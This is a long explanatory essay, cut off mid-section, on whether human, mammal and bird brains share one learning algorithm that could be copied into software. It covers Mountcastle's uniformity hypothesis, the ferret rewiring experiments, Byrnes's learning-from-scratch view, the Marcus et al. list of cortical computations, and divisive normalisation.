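# Whether human, mammal and bird brains share a computation that could be copied as an algorithm

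## The claim and the brains it compares

Birds and mammals solve many of the same problems with forebrains that look very different. Mammals rely on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that covers the brain and handles much of perception, planning and, in people, language. Birds lack this sheet, and most of their forebrain consists of cell clusters, which the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno called "unspecified balls of neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. Yet ravens will turn down a small reward and pick a tool that earns them a bigger one the next day (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024, *Why birds are smart*). Some researchers conclude that the two kinds of brain run much the same computation, and that a programmer who understood it could write it as a computer program.

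Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds a version of this view. In a comment under the post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes wrote that a cortical column (a small vertical unit of the neocortex) in humans is "doing a similar calculation as a cortical column in rats", and extended the comparison to the "equivalent bundle of cells" in the pallium, or upper forebrain, of a bird or a lizard. Byrnes thinks human intelligence takes a great many such columns, suitable starting connections between regions, and guiding signals from below the cortex, such as those that flag human speech as something to attend to.

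AI forecasters are interested in this claim. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a network of linked hypotheses, includes the uniformity of the neocortex among them. If one simple procedure does everything the neocortex does, other simple procedures may also become highly intelligent when scaled up, and the project uses this possibility in a Bayesian estimate of how hard further gains in intelligence will be. Alex Zhu, who reviewed the evidence on uniformity, treats it as a background variable in forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and solve problems across most domains that humans can handle. Byrnes also has a safety reason for his interest. A machine that learned the way the cortex does would store its knowledge in a vast unlabeled structure, and its programmers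 would have trouble locating the concept "cure Alzheimer's" in it to set as the machine's goal.

### Two forebrains

Every vertebrate has a pallium. In mammals it includes the neocortex and older structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The whole cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but contains only 19% of its neurons, according to Güntürkün and colleagues. In primates, about nine tenths of the cortex is neocortex.

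According to the 2024 review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, cells in the deeper of the six layers send signals outside the cortex, while cells nearer the surface send them to other cortical areas, sometimes in the opposite hemisphere. Layer 4, in between, is a key entry point for input. Fibres running vertically through the layers connect cells into columns. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes the column's wiring as a circuit that repeats across the cortical sheet, with horizontal fibres joining each column to the others. If this circuit really is the same everywhere, it is what neuroscientists call a canonical microcircuit.

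A bird's pallium has two large divisions. The Wulst, or hyperpallium, forms the upper part, and most anatomists accept that it and the neocortex evolved from the same ancestral structure. It handles touch and one of the bird's two main visual pathways. The dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) lies below it, under a fluid-filled cavity, and handles hearing, the other visual pathway and sensation from the face and beak. The DVR has no obvious counterpart in mammals. Lizards also have a DVR and a thin, three-layered cortex. Researchers still dispute how many basic divisions the vertebrate pallium has and which divisions correspond across species, as the 2026 study *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes.

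Researchers who traced fibres in the sensory areas of both the Wulst and the DVR found layers and columns much like a mammal's, so the bird brain is not made only of clusters, as was once thought. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues, 2021) stresses that this arrangement is limited to the sensory areas. It is absent from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an area towards the back of the DVR whose neurons support working memory and rule-following and track upcoming decisions. In mammals, the prefrontal cortex does this work. The part of a crow's brain that does the most ape-like work is therefore also one of the parts that look least like cortex, which is hard to reconcile with the view that layers make intelligence possible.

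The comparison is also strange because the brains differ so much in size. Crow and parrot brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. The difference in pallial neurons is smaller, because birds pack their neurons more densely and have a larger share of them in the pallium, but a raven still has only about 1.2 billion, compared with about 7.4 billion in a chimpanzee.

The lines leading to birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) gives a median date for the split of 319 million years ago across 30 molecular studies, with a spread from 308.5 to 334.7 million. It also describes clawed footprints from Victoria, Australia, in rock that is probably 354 to 359 million years old. The animal that left them most likely already belonged to the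 reptile line, which would make the split at least about 35 million years older than the molecular dates suggest.

Anything the two groups share today has therefore either lasted through all that time or arisen more than once. Biologists call a shared feature homologous if both species kept it from a common ancestor, and convergent if the ancestor lacked it and each line evolved it separately, as octopuses and mammals did with camera-like eyes. Two brains can share features of both kinds. The pallium as a whole is homologous in birds and mammals, but according to Güntürkün and colleagues (2021), the NCL and the prefrontal cortex do equivalent work without being homologous. Byrnes's claim could be true in either case, because it concerns whether the calculations are similar now, not how they became similar.

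### What would count as the same computation

How alike two brains are depends on the level at which they are described. The usual levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who illustrated them with a cash register. The level of *computation* describes what problem the register solves and why. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the order in which a customer unloads the basket should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of *algorithm* describes how the register adds, including which symbols stand for the numbers and what procedure combines them, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The level of *implementation* describes the physical parts, such as gears or transistors.

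The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child who adds on paper, right to left, may follow the same algorithm as a cash register while sharing no parts with it. Two registers may print identical totals although one works in binary and the other in decimal. Someone who saw only the receipts could not tell these cases apart, and much of the evidence on crows and apes is similarly limited to output, in their case behavior.

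Ravens, for example, performed about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a battery of tests that psychologists designed for primates, except in spatial skills. This shows that the animals can solve similar problems. Mistakes are better evidence of how they solve them, because different algorithms tend to go wrong in different ways. Pigeons, like monkeys, tell two numbers apart more easily when the difference between them is larger, and their judgments follow Weber's law: the smallest difference an animal can notice grows in proportion to the quantities. Young corvids, the family of crows and ravens, go through the same stages as children in learning that hidden objects still exist, and make the same errors along the way. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude from cases like these that birds and mammals use similar mental algorithms.

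The word "algorithm" has two meanings here. Güntürkün and colleagues use it for the selection and order of mental steps in a task, while Byrnes uses it for the lower-level, general procedure by which a patch of tissue learns from whatever signals reach it. Two animals could go through the same steps in a counting task but have learned those steps by quite different rules, so the behavioural evidence bears on Byrnes's claim only indirectly. Differences in behaviour are also hard to interpret. Pigeons use the same kinds of strategy as crows, but they need many more trials to learn an association and generalise less well to similar features, which might reflect one learning procedure with different settings or two procedures. Behaviour alone probably cannot settle this, which is why so much of the dispute is about wiring and recordings from single neurons.

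For someone who wants to build a machine, the similarity that matters is in the algorithm. The builder couldn't tell from similar abilities alone which procedure to copy, since different procedures can produce the same abilities. The brains don't have to match in every cell and layer.

### Copying an algorithm and copying a brain

"Replicating the brain" can mean two different projects. One is emulation, which involves scanning a particular brain, mapping its cells and connections, and simulating the map in the hope of reproducing that individual's memories and habits. The other is algorithmic replication, in which a programmer works out the procedure by which brains in general learn and writes software that follows it. The software starts out ignorant and has to learn, as an infant does.

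Byrnes means the second, and thinks it is far easier. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Biologists have its complete wiring diagram, but after decades of recording and modelling they still cannot fully explain how the cells produce their output. That output is a rhythmic oscillation, which a programmer can produce with a single line of Python. Byrnes generalises that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write ordinary code that does the same useful thing, however complicated the biology.

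The ganglion is a little too convenient as an example, because everyone already knew what it was for. Nobody has a comparably short and agreed description of what a patch of neocortex does, and finding one is most of the task. Byrnes is optimistic, arguing that the neocortex has a recognisable overall job, which is to learn patterns, build a predictive model and choose actions that bring reward, so anything useful in it should make sense as a contribution to that job. Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where many instincts reside. An instinct there might have helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and evolution would have kept it even if there were no tidy account of what it computes.

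Emulation offers no such shortcut, because a person's character may depend on those untidy details. When a reader asked about uploading minds, Byrnes doubted that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would reproduce the person, and expected human-level AI to come first.

There is a second reason to think the algorithm is simpler than the brain that runs it. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, an essay Byrnes last revised in January 2026, compares the brain with artificial neural networks. A trained network contains enormous complexity that no engineer designed, because a fairly short learning rule produced it from data. If the cortex works likewise, most of the intricacy of an adult brain is learned content that a programmer would not have to write by hand. Byrnes does not claim to know how long the rest would take, and allows for five years as well as a hundred.

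### Five steps that can fail separately

Put in order, the argument from brains to general AI runs as follows.

1. The neocortex runs one computation throughout, and its regions differ mainly in their inputs, connections and settings.
2. That computation is the same in humans as in other mammals.
3. Birds share it, in a pallium without a neocortex.
4. People can work out the procedure behind it and write it as a program.
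5. That program, at sufficient scale, would be generally intelligent.

If the neocortex ran many computations, there would be no single algorithm to copy. Byrnes thinks the engineering could go ahead anyway, because programmers could take the layout of the cortex's roughly 180 distinguishable areas from published neuroscience. A program modelled on human cortex might still work even if the claim were wrong about birds. But birds provide evidence about what a copy can leave out. If clusters of cells in a crow run the same algorithm as columns in an ape, the cortex's six layers are a detail of implementation that programmers can ignore.

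If humans and other mammals share the algorithm, researchers could study it in mice, where they can do far more invasive experiments. But the algorithm alone would not be enough to produce human abilities, since a rat would have it too and does not hold conversations or invent technology. Everything that separates people from rats would then have to come from the number of columns, the connections between them, the signals that steer them, or what people learn from one another. The word "generally" in the last step also needs a limit. Byrnes grants that the cortex could not learn just anything, and that its algorithm would fail completely in a universe where any sequence of events became less likely to recur once it had happened. Byrnes considers such domains very strange and unlikely to come up.

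Those who think one algorithm runs throughout the cortex follow a hypothesis that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think instead that the mind has many innate modules, which natural selection shaped for different jobs. Other critics reject the idea of extracting a program at all, because they think what a brain does is inseparable from the living tissue that does it. Some bird researchers attribute the similarities with mammals to circuits that both groups inherited, while others, with support from cell atlases published in 2025, think the circuits for complex cognition evolved twice. Researchers also disagree about whether humans just have more of what other mammals have or whether human brains added something qualitatively new.

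## The view that one algorithm runs throughout the cortex

Under a microscope, one piece of neocortex looks much like another. The regions that handle sound resemble those that handle touch or control muscles, and even Broca's area, which helps produce speech, has the same layers and types of cell. The differences are subtle enough that trained anatomists disagree about them. Vernon Mountcastle had recorded from neurons in the touch areas of cats and monkeys since the 1950s, and in 1978 he argued that the regions look alike because they do the same thing. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision only because of what connects to it.

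Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, present the hypothesis that one fundamental algorithm underlies all or most of what the cortex computes, with many copies running at once on different input. Each copy is a bundle of columns with about 60,000 cells and a thousand times as many connections, most of which reach no further than a couple of millimetres. The hypothesis allows for substantial input to the cortex from brain regions below it.

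The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins later described Mountcastle's idea as an "algorithm" in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*, which brought it to many programmers. Hawkins reasoned that if the cortex sees and hears by the same process, that process must not depend on any particular sense. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle had written only of a similar "processing" function. Mountcastle's 1997 review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, claims that the repeated modules are basically similar only within each of the brain's large entities. Between entities, it allows them to differ in cell types, connections and even "mode of neuronal processing". This is the uniformity hypothesis if a large entity is the whole neocortex. If it is a single area, such as the primary visual cortex, the claim is much weaker, and opponents of a common algorithm could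 accept it.

### The circuit that repeats

Neuroscientists now know a good deal about how the layers connect, so the case for uniformity no longer depends on how the cortex looks. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) combines findings from mice, monkeys and people. One of its main sources is an electron-microscope reconstruction of a complete column from the part of a mouse's cortex that receives touch from the whiskers, so a whisker is a convenient example.

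In the classical account, when something brushes a whisker, the signal travels to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and from there into the cortex, mainly to layer 4. Cells in layer 4 excite cells in layer 3, which excite cells in layer 5, and layer 5 sends the result out. Newer data show that layer 4 also has strong direct connections to layer 5, that some cells in layer 5 feed back to layers 2 and 3, and that fibres from the thalamus can activate layer 5 without going through layer 4.

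Cells of the same type also excite one another, which lets a column amplify a faint pattern in its input. Each layer also has inhibitory cells, which the surrounding excitatory cells activate. Without them, this recurrent excitation would soon make every cell fire at once. The inhibitory cells come in several classes with different targets. Pvalb cells (the names come from marker molecules) inhibit pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, at or near the cell body. Sst cells inhibit them further out, on the branches where inputs arrive. VIP cells mostly inhibit other inhibitory cells, which frees nearby pyramidal cells from inhibition (disinhibition).

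The cells that send signals out also specialise. One kind of pyramidal cell in layer 5 projects to targets below the cortex, such as those that control movement. A second kind in the same layer projects within the forebrain, and excites the first kind without receiving excitation in return. Some cells in layer 6 project back to the thalamus. Between cortical areas, at least in monkeys, feedforward signals, which travel away from the senses, start in layers 3 and 5, while feedback signals start in layers 2 and 6. Connected areas often have feedforward fibres running one way and feedback fibres the other.

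Granier and colleagues report that the same kinds of cell and wiring patterns recur across mammal species and across cortical areas with very different functions, and think this suggests a single "algorithmic motif". The similarity is qualitative. Gene activity varies greatly between areas in excitatory cells, though not in inhibitory cells, and individual species have their own specialisations. The evidence is also patchy. For example, the account of connections between areas combines data from monkeys and mice, and the mouse study did not separate layer 2 from layer 3.

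Even a perfect diagram of the connections between cell types would not reveal the algorithm, just as the diagram of the crustacean ganglion has not. It would also leave out the rules by which individual connections strengthen or weaken, which are central to any learning algorithm. Two areas with the same diagram could therefore learn differently.

### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

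If regions differ mainly in their inputs, then changing a region's input early enough should change what it does. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes surgery on one-day-old ferrets. The researchers cut the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus and destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes usually end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the primary auditory cortex along its usual connections. At the time of the surgery, fibres from the thalamus had not yet entered the main part of the developing cortex, so the cortex had had little chance to organise itself around sound.

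The primary auditory cortex normally contains a map of pitch, which is one-dimensional because the inner ear sorts sounds along a line from low to high. In the rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues instead found a map of visual space there, with two dimensions like the retina (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*).

In a normal primary visual cortex, each neuron responds best to lines at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons tend to share a preference, forming patches, and around certain points the preferred angle rotates in a pinwheel pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for this structure in the rewired auditory cortex of adult ferrets. They showed the ferrets striped patterns and imaged the exposed cortex, since active tissue reflects light differently. The rewired cortex had the same kinds of patches and pinwheels, and recordings from single cells showed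 that they were as selective for angle as cells in the normal visual cortex. In two ordinary ferrets, the auditory cortex did not respond to the patterns.

The new map was less orderly than the one in the visual cortex, though. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. The long horizontal fibres that link columns were arranged in a pattern partway between those of ordinary visual and auditory cortex. When the researchers injected a tracer at one point in the rewired cortex, it labelled about 12 clusters of connected cells, as many as in the visual cortex and three times as many as in ordinary auditory cortex. But the clusters were less evenly spaced than in the visual cortex.

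Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were sharply tuned, but their map was untidy. The usual explanation for sharp tuning is that fibres from the thalamus give a cell only a slight bias towards one angle, and recurrent excitation in the cortex amplifies it. The auditory cortex evidently has circuitry that can do this. The untidy map might mean that it also has a built-in layout that visual input can only partly overwrite, and Sharma and colleagues do infer some limits on plasticity. But the map might also be untidy because most of the fibres that reached the auditory thalamus came from a different class of retinal cell from those that supply the normal visual cortex. Jacob Cannell, who defends a version of the uniformity view, suggests that the crude surgery could account for the shortfall.

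Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested how rewired ferrets behaved, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when there was a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if they took the signal for a sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired side, although their sight was less sharp there. The ferrets clearly grouped the light with other lights and not with sounds. Mind Hacks also concludes that they experienced it as visual, but a choice of direction can't show that.

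The effect does not seem limited to ferrets or to hearing. Other researchers rerouted visual input to the touch cortex of hamsters, and Dean and colleagues report that cells there became selective for the angle and direction of what the animals saw.

### New functions or old capacities

Blindness and brain surgery have provided looser versions of the same experiment in people. Blind people use their visual cortex to read braille and to navigate by echolocation, which involves making clicks and listening to the echoes. Surgeons removed the left half of one man's brain when he was five, and he grew up to have above-average intelligence, finished college and kept a steady job.

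The missing hemisphere is the weakest of these cases. Nearly every region in the left half of the brain has a counterpart in the right, so the man's recovery shows that a region can take over the work of its counterpart. It is much less clear that an arbitrary patch of cortex could have done the same.

All the plasticity evidence, including the ferret experiments, has a rival explanation. Alex Zhu compares the cortex with stem cells, which start out alike and then specialise according to the signals around them. A stem cell that becomes muscle follows a program already in its genes rather than learning to be muscle. Each patch of cortex might likewise contain several ready-made programs and switch on the visual one when its input has the statistical patterns of vision. The ferret experiments would then have revealed a stored visual program in the auditory cortex.

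Some findings point to preparation of this sort. When experimenters covered animals' eyes in turn, so that the two eyes never saw at the same time, both eyes still developed the same map of preferred angles. Artificially stimulating the optic nerve in ferrets blurred the tuning of individual cells but left the map intact. Sharma and colleagues reply that these interventions came late, often after the map had begun to form, whereas theirs came before. That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't rule out a stored program that early visual activity triggers.

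Tamar Makin and John Krakauer make a related objection in "Against Cortical Reorganisation", which re-examines ten classic studies of the brain's ability to reorganise. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), they accept that the brain adapted in these cases but deny that any region took on a function unrelated to its old one. They argue that the brain instead used latent capacities present since birth. Applied to braille, this would mean that a sighted person's visual cortex can already make some use of fine spatial patterns from the fingertips, and that blindness makes this ability easier to detect.

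Defenders of uniformity can accept much of Makin and Krakauer's argument. If the auditory cortex can process images from birth, its circuit may never have been specifically auditory. A shared algorithm also doesn't imply that adult regions could exchange functions, because each has spent years learning from one kind of input. The Information Philosopher notes that Mountcastle distinguished uniformity from Karl Lashley's concept of equipotentiality, under which parts of the cortex can take over one another's functions. But latent capacities might also be narrow and differ from region to region. Makin and Krakauer's argument is therefore compatible with uniformity, but it implies that a region's change of function doesn't establish that the region could perform any function.

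Zhu answers the stem-cell explanation by pointing to deep learning. Zhu once thought that recognising images, speaking and playing Go probably drew on a mix of different abilities. Then a single general method, training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, matched or beat people at such different tasks. Evolution cannot have stored a program for Go or braille, and a general learning procedure now looks like the simpler explanation of how people manage them. As Zhu says, this makes it more likely that the cortex runs such a procedure, but it does not prove it.

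Andrew Saxe and colleagues compared algorithms with the cortex more directly. They tested several learning algorithms that need no labelled examples, and found that the patterns the algorithms picked out of sensory data resembled those to which neurons in the primary sensory areas respond. Dean and colleagues note that the algorithms gave similar results and that none was obviously the best. Neurons' response patterns are therefore not enough to identify the algorithm that produced them, and two areas could fit the predictions equally well while running different algorithms. For this reason, Cannell overstates the result in calling it a computational proof of the one-algorithm hypothesis.

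### Learning from scratch

If the whole cortex runs one procedure, Byrnes explains, one part sees and another plans because of what they have learned. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* proposes that the cortex's outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning. Byrnes extends this to the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, and the cerebellum at the back of the brain. The three regions together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which in Byrnes's scheme steer the learning, work from birth.

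On this view, genes still supply a rule for changing connections, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Animals can also have elaborate instincts, as long as circuits outside the cortex produce them. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run.

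The cortex could learn from scratch without using the same algorithm throughout. Byrnes would still count it as learning from scratch if the cortex contained 50,000 different learning algorithms that all started from nothing. Uniformity is a better reason to infer learning from scratch than the reverse, since Byrnes sees no way for regions with the same algorithm to end up with such different skills unless they learned them. As an example from AI, Byrnes points to transformers, the network design behind chatbots, which can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on the data and training signals.

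Cannell holds a similar view, the universal learning hypothesis, that every significant mental algorithm is learned. Only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. Cannell argues from the size of the genome. Genes can specify each connection in an animal with 1,000 neurons, but the human primary visual cortex alone has about 200 million, so the genes must specify a small pattern and repeat it. Byrnes similarly argues that a genome of less than one gigabyte could not specify each connection of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. This is a good argument against a genome that dictates every connection, but a weaker one against a genome that specifies a few dozen patterns for different areas, since that would take little extra code.

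Byrnes also argues from granule cells, which many areas of the cortex have in layer 4. These cells are thought to combine incoming signals in many ways, making similar inputs easier to tell apart. Byrnes suspects that, within a small neighbourhood, chance decides which cell connects to which fibre. If so, genes could not specify in advance what to do with a given cell's output, and the cells receiving it would have to learn. In fruit flies, the equivalent connections differ even between genetically identical individuals. But Byrnes is unsure whether this randomness also occurs in vertebrates, and some cortical areas lack granule cells.

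Newborns should provide a good test of the hypothesis, but the evidence is messy. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. This fits the hypothesis well. Other cases are harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. Researchers also often cannot tell which part of the brain produces a behaviour. They have even disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue.

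A reader commenting on the essay objected more specifically that neurons in the visual cortex prefer certain angles even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut since before they could see. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, the spontaneous bursts of activity that cross the retina early in development. The reader answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex. This fits Byrnes's idea that the waves might serve as fake sensory data for the cortex to learn from. It also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because growth and learning overlap and the brain has no clear untrained stage.

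Byrnes proposed asking instead whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The reader thought it might, though it could take longer to learn without evolution's shortcuts. This is probably the more useful question for a programmer. Byrnes's confidence in the hypothesis comes mostly from years of assuming it and finding that it leads to satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable basis for continuing to work with it, but it isn't independent evidence.

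### What the hypothesis allows to vary

Everyone in this debate accepts that the cortex varies from place to place. Hawkins grants this and claims only that the common part is very large. Layers differ in thickness, and cells differ in shape and density. Even the number of layers varies, from three in some older parts of the cortex to more than six in the visual cortex of primates. Areas also connect to one another and to the rest of the brain in a systematic pattern.

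Byrnes compares most of these differences to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training a neural network, such as the number of units in a layer or how fast connections change. These settings can make a network much better or worse at a task without changing its learning procedure. In this analogy, cortical areas can differ in layer thickness or learning rate and still run the same algorithm. Some settings may change with age, which would explain why certain skills are easiest to learn early in life, and chemicals such as acetylcholine may adjust others from moment to moment. The large-scale wiring between regions corresponds to the network's architecture. Areas might also have different loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces.

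Byrnes gives a reason to think that this does more than excuse exceptions. Anatomists find a fairly continuous range of intermediate forms between three-layered and six-layered cortex. Unrelated algorithms don't have working intermediates. For example, nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each left a useful program. But an engineer can gradually shrink some blocks of a neural network until they disappear, and the network will still learn at each stage. We would therefore expect gradual anatomical change if the different kinds of cortex were variations on one algorithm.

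It isn't conclusive, because a gradual change in a circuit can produce an abrupt change in what the circuit does. For instance, if slightly denser connections make cells excite one another strongly enough, a circuit that used to amplify its input can start to work as a memory, staying active after the input has gone.

The motor cortex is hard to fit to this view because it has little or no layer 4, where input usually enters. Byrnes is inclined to count even this as a different setting of the same algorithm. But if a whole layer can be missing without changing the algorithm, it is hard to say what would count as a different one. Byrnes does offer a practical standard, predicting that a researcher who understood one area in detail would be well on the way to understanding any other. This could be false, but nobody yet understands an area well enough to test the prediction.

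Much of the difficulty of copying the cortex could also lie in the settings. Early networks in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer were poor at recognising images. Engineers did better with convolutional networks, whose wiring makes them look for patterns among neighbouring pixels anywhere in a picture. Somebody had to design that wiring, even though, as Byrnes points out, a convolutional network still learns from scratch, because its connection strengths start out random. A programmer who had the cortex's learning rule might still need to find an architecture that let it learn in a reasonable time, or copy one from anatomy.

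Dean and colleagues are more cautious than Hawkins or Byrnes about how widely the hypothesis applies. They see some evidence for a single algorithm in the primary areas for sight, hearing, touch and movement, but think it premature to generalise even to the secondary areas. The prefrontal cortex is needed to arrange thoughts and actions into steps towards a goal. To them, this seems to need more sophisticated inference than the algorithms proposed for the senses, unless the sensory areas turn out to have that ability too. The rewiring experiments concerned sensory cortex, so the evidence for uniformity is weakest for the prefrontal cortex, the region that matters most for planning.

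## The view that the cortex runs many different computations

Thomas Dean helped to write the 2012 account of the single-algorithm hypothesis, but argued against it in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), which he wrote with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, and Adam Marblestone, then at MIT. They asked whether the search for one canonical circuit was misguided. After nearly four decades, neuroscientists still did not agree that such a circuit existed, either as a wiring pattern or as a function. There was also little evidence that a uniform architecture could do everything the cortex does in a simple mammal, let alone produce language.

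They also pointed to deep learning networks, which they saw as the software version of a uniform cortex. These networks recognised images and speech well but had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. Such networks now do both well, so that argument no longer holds, but the disagreement about the cortex continues. Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, asked whether brains use a small number of canonical circuit computations and concluded that the data to decide did not yet exist. Researchers have long failed to find a shared algorithm, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

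Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex has a set of elementary operations, similar to the basic instructions of a microprocessor, and that some operations are more common in some areas than in others. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they give a list of ten, which they call a preliminary guess.

| Computation | Proposed mechanism | Proposed location |
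|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Cells detect simple features, and later cells pool their outputs | Visual system |
| Recognising patterns in space and time | Areas exchange probabilities up and down a hierarchy | Sensory areas |
| Learning efficient codes | Cells compete, so that only a few respond to each input | Sensory and other systems |
| Working memory | Recurrent excitation keeps a pattern active | Prefrontal cortex |
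| Decision making | Reward strengthens successful choices; rival options inhibit one another | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |
| Routing information | Inhibition, rhythms or context open some pathways and close others | Many areas |
| Gain control | Divisive normalisation | Many areas |
| Sequencing events | Groups of cells trigger one another in a chain, or memory stores items with their positions | Language, motor and prefrontal areas |
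| Representing and transforming variables | A population of cells jointly encodes a quantity | Motor and higher areas |
| Variable binding | Pointers, switchable registers or multiplied vectors | Higher areas, some with the basal ganglia |

The cortex could run all ten computations and still be uniform, because every column might contain the circuitry for all of them. The list places routing and gain control in many areas, and two of its entries also involve the basal ganglia, structures below the cortex that help select actions. The case against uniformity therefore depends on the stronger claim that some areas have circuitry or learning rules that others lack.

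Marcus and colleagues describe how cortical areas could run different computations yet look alike under a microscope. Development might lay down the same layers and cell shapes everywhere, then finish the wiring differently in each area. For example, layer 5 cells with one molecular tag might connect only to cells with a matching tag, while layer 5 cells with another tag might strengthen connections to whichever neighbours fire with them. Evolution often duplicates a structure, after which the copies diverge. Marcus and colleagues also point out that the optic fibres in the rewired ferrets found their way using chemical cues that visual and auditory areas share. They knew of no successful attempt to do the same with the prefrontal cortex.

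### Gain control as division

Divisive normalisation is the easiest entry to write down exactly. It divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group of neurons. In the form that Lian and Burkitt (2025) give in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, the response R of neuron i is

Rᵢ = γDᵢⁿ / (ρⁿ + ΣₖDₖⁿ)

Here Dᵢ is the input driving neuron i, and the sum runs over every neuron in the pool, including neuron i. The constant γ sets the maximum response, ρ sets how strong the input must be before responses level off, and n exaggerates differences between inputs.

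Suppose the pool has two neurons, A and B, with γ = 100 spikes per second, ρ = 10 and n = 2. An image drives A with a strength of 20 and B with a strength of 10. A then fires at 100 × 400 / (100 + 400 + 100), or about 67 spikes per second, and B at about 17. If the contrast of the image doubles, the drives become 40 and 20, but A's rate rises only to about 76 and B's to about 19. A still fires four times as fast as B, so the relative pattern of firing stays the same.

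The formula also predicts suppression. A drive of 20 to A alone produces 80 spikes per second. If a second stimulus drives B with 20 and has no direct effect on A, A's rate falls to 44. Cells in the primary visual cortex behave this way when an experimenter adds stripes at an angle that would not excite them.

Researchers have found normalisation in many cortical areas, but also in the retina and in the smell system of fruit flies, which have no cortex. Its presence across the cortex therefore may not show that cortical areas share an algorithm. It may be a good solution to a common problem, since neurons have a limited range of firing rates. The circuits that perform it also vary, so in Marr's terms they share a computation but not an implementation. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* (2020) reports that normalisation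 in the macaque primary visual cortex differs between layers in its spatial scale, tuning and timing.

The example also shows that one formula can produce two entries on the list, depending on the exponent n. With n = 2, a twofold difference in drive becomes a fourfold difference in response. With n = 8, it becomes a 256-fold difference, so A fires at 99 spikes per second and B almost stops. This amounts to selecting a winner, which is one of the mechanisms listed under decision making. Measured exponents in the primary visual cortex are only about 1 to 3.5, so no single visual area covers this whole range. But Dehghani (2026), in *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits*, notes that one recurrent circuit of excitatory and inhibitory cells can perform both gain control and selection.

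Lian and Burkitt connect gain control to another entry, the learning of efficient codes. In their two-layer network, the first layer subtracts the network's prediction from the input and passes on the error. Cells in the second layer adjust their activity to reduce this error, while a further term limits how active each cell becomes. After training on patches of ten natural images, the second layer contained cells like those in the primary visual cortex, and their responses levelled off at high contrast, as normalisation predicts. The model learned its connections, which the normalisation formula takes as given. This result is a good reason not to count the ten entries as ten algorithms, although the model covers only early vision, not sequencing or binding.

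### Binding a value to a variable

Variable binding links a placeholder to whatever currently fills it, such as *x* to 2 in algebra. *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity* (2020) gives the example "Charlie is my parrot". A listener can use this link at once, even with no past experience connecting the name to the bird. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" activate the same three concepts, so a brain must also represent which animal chased the other.

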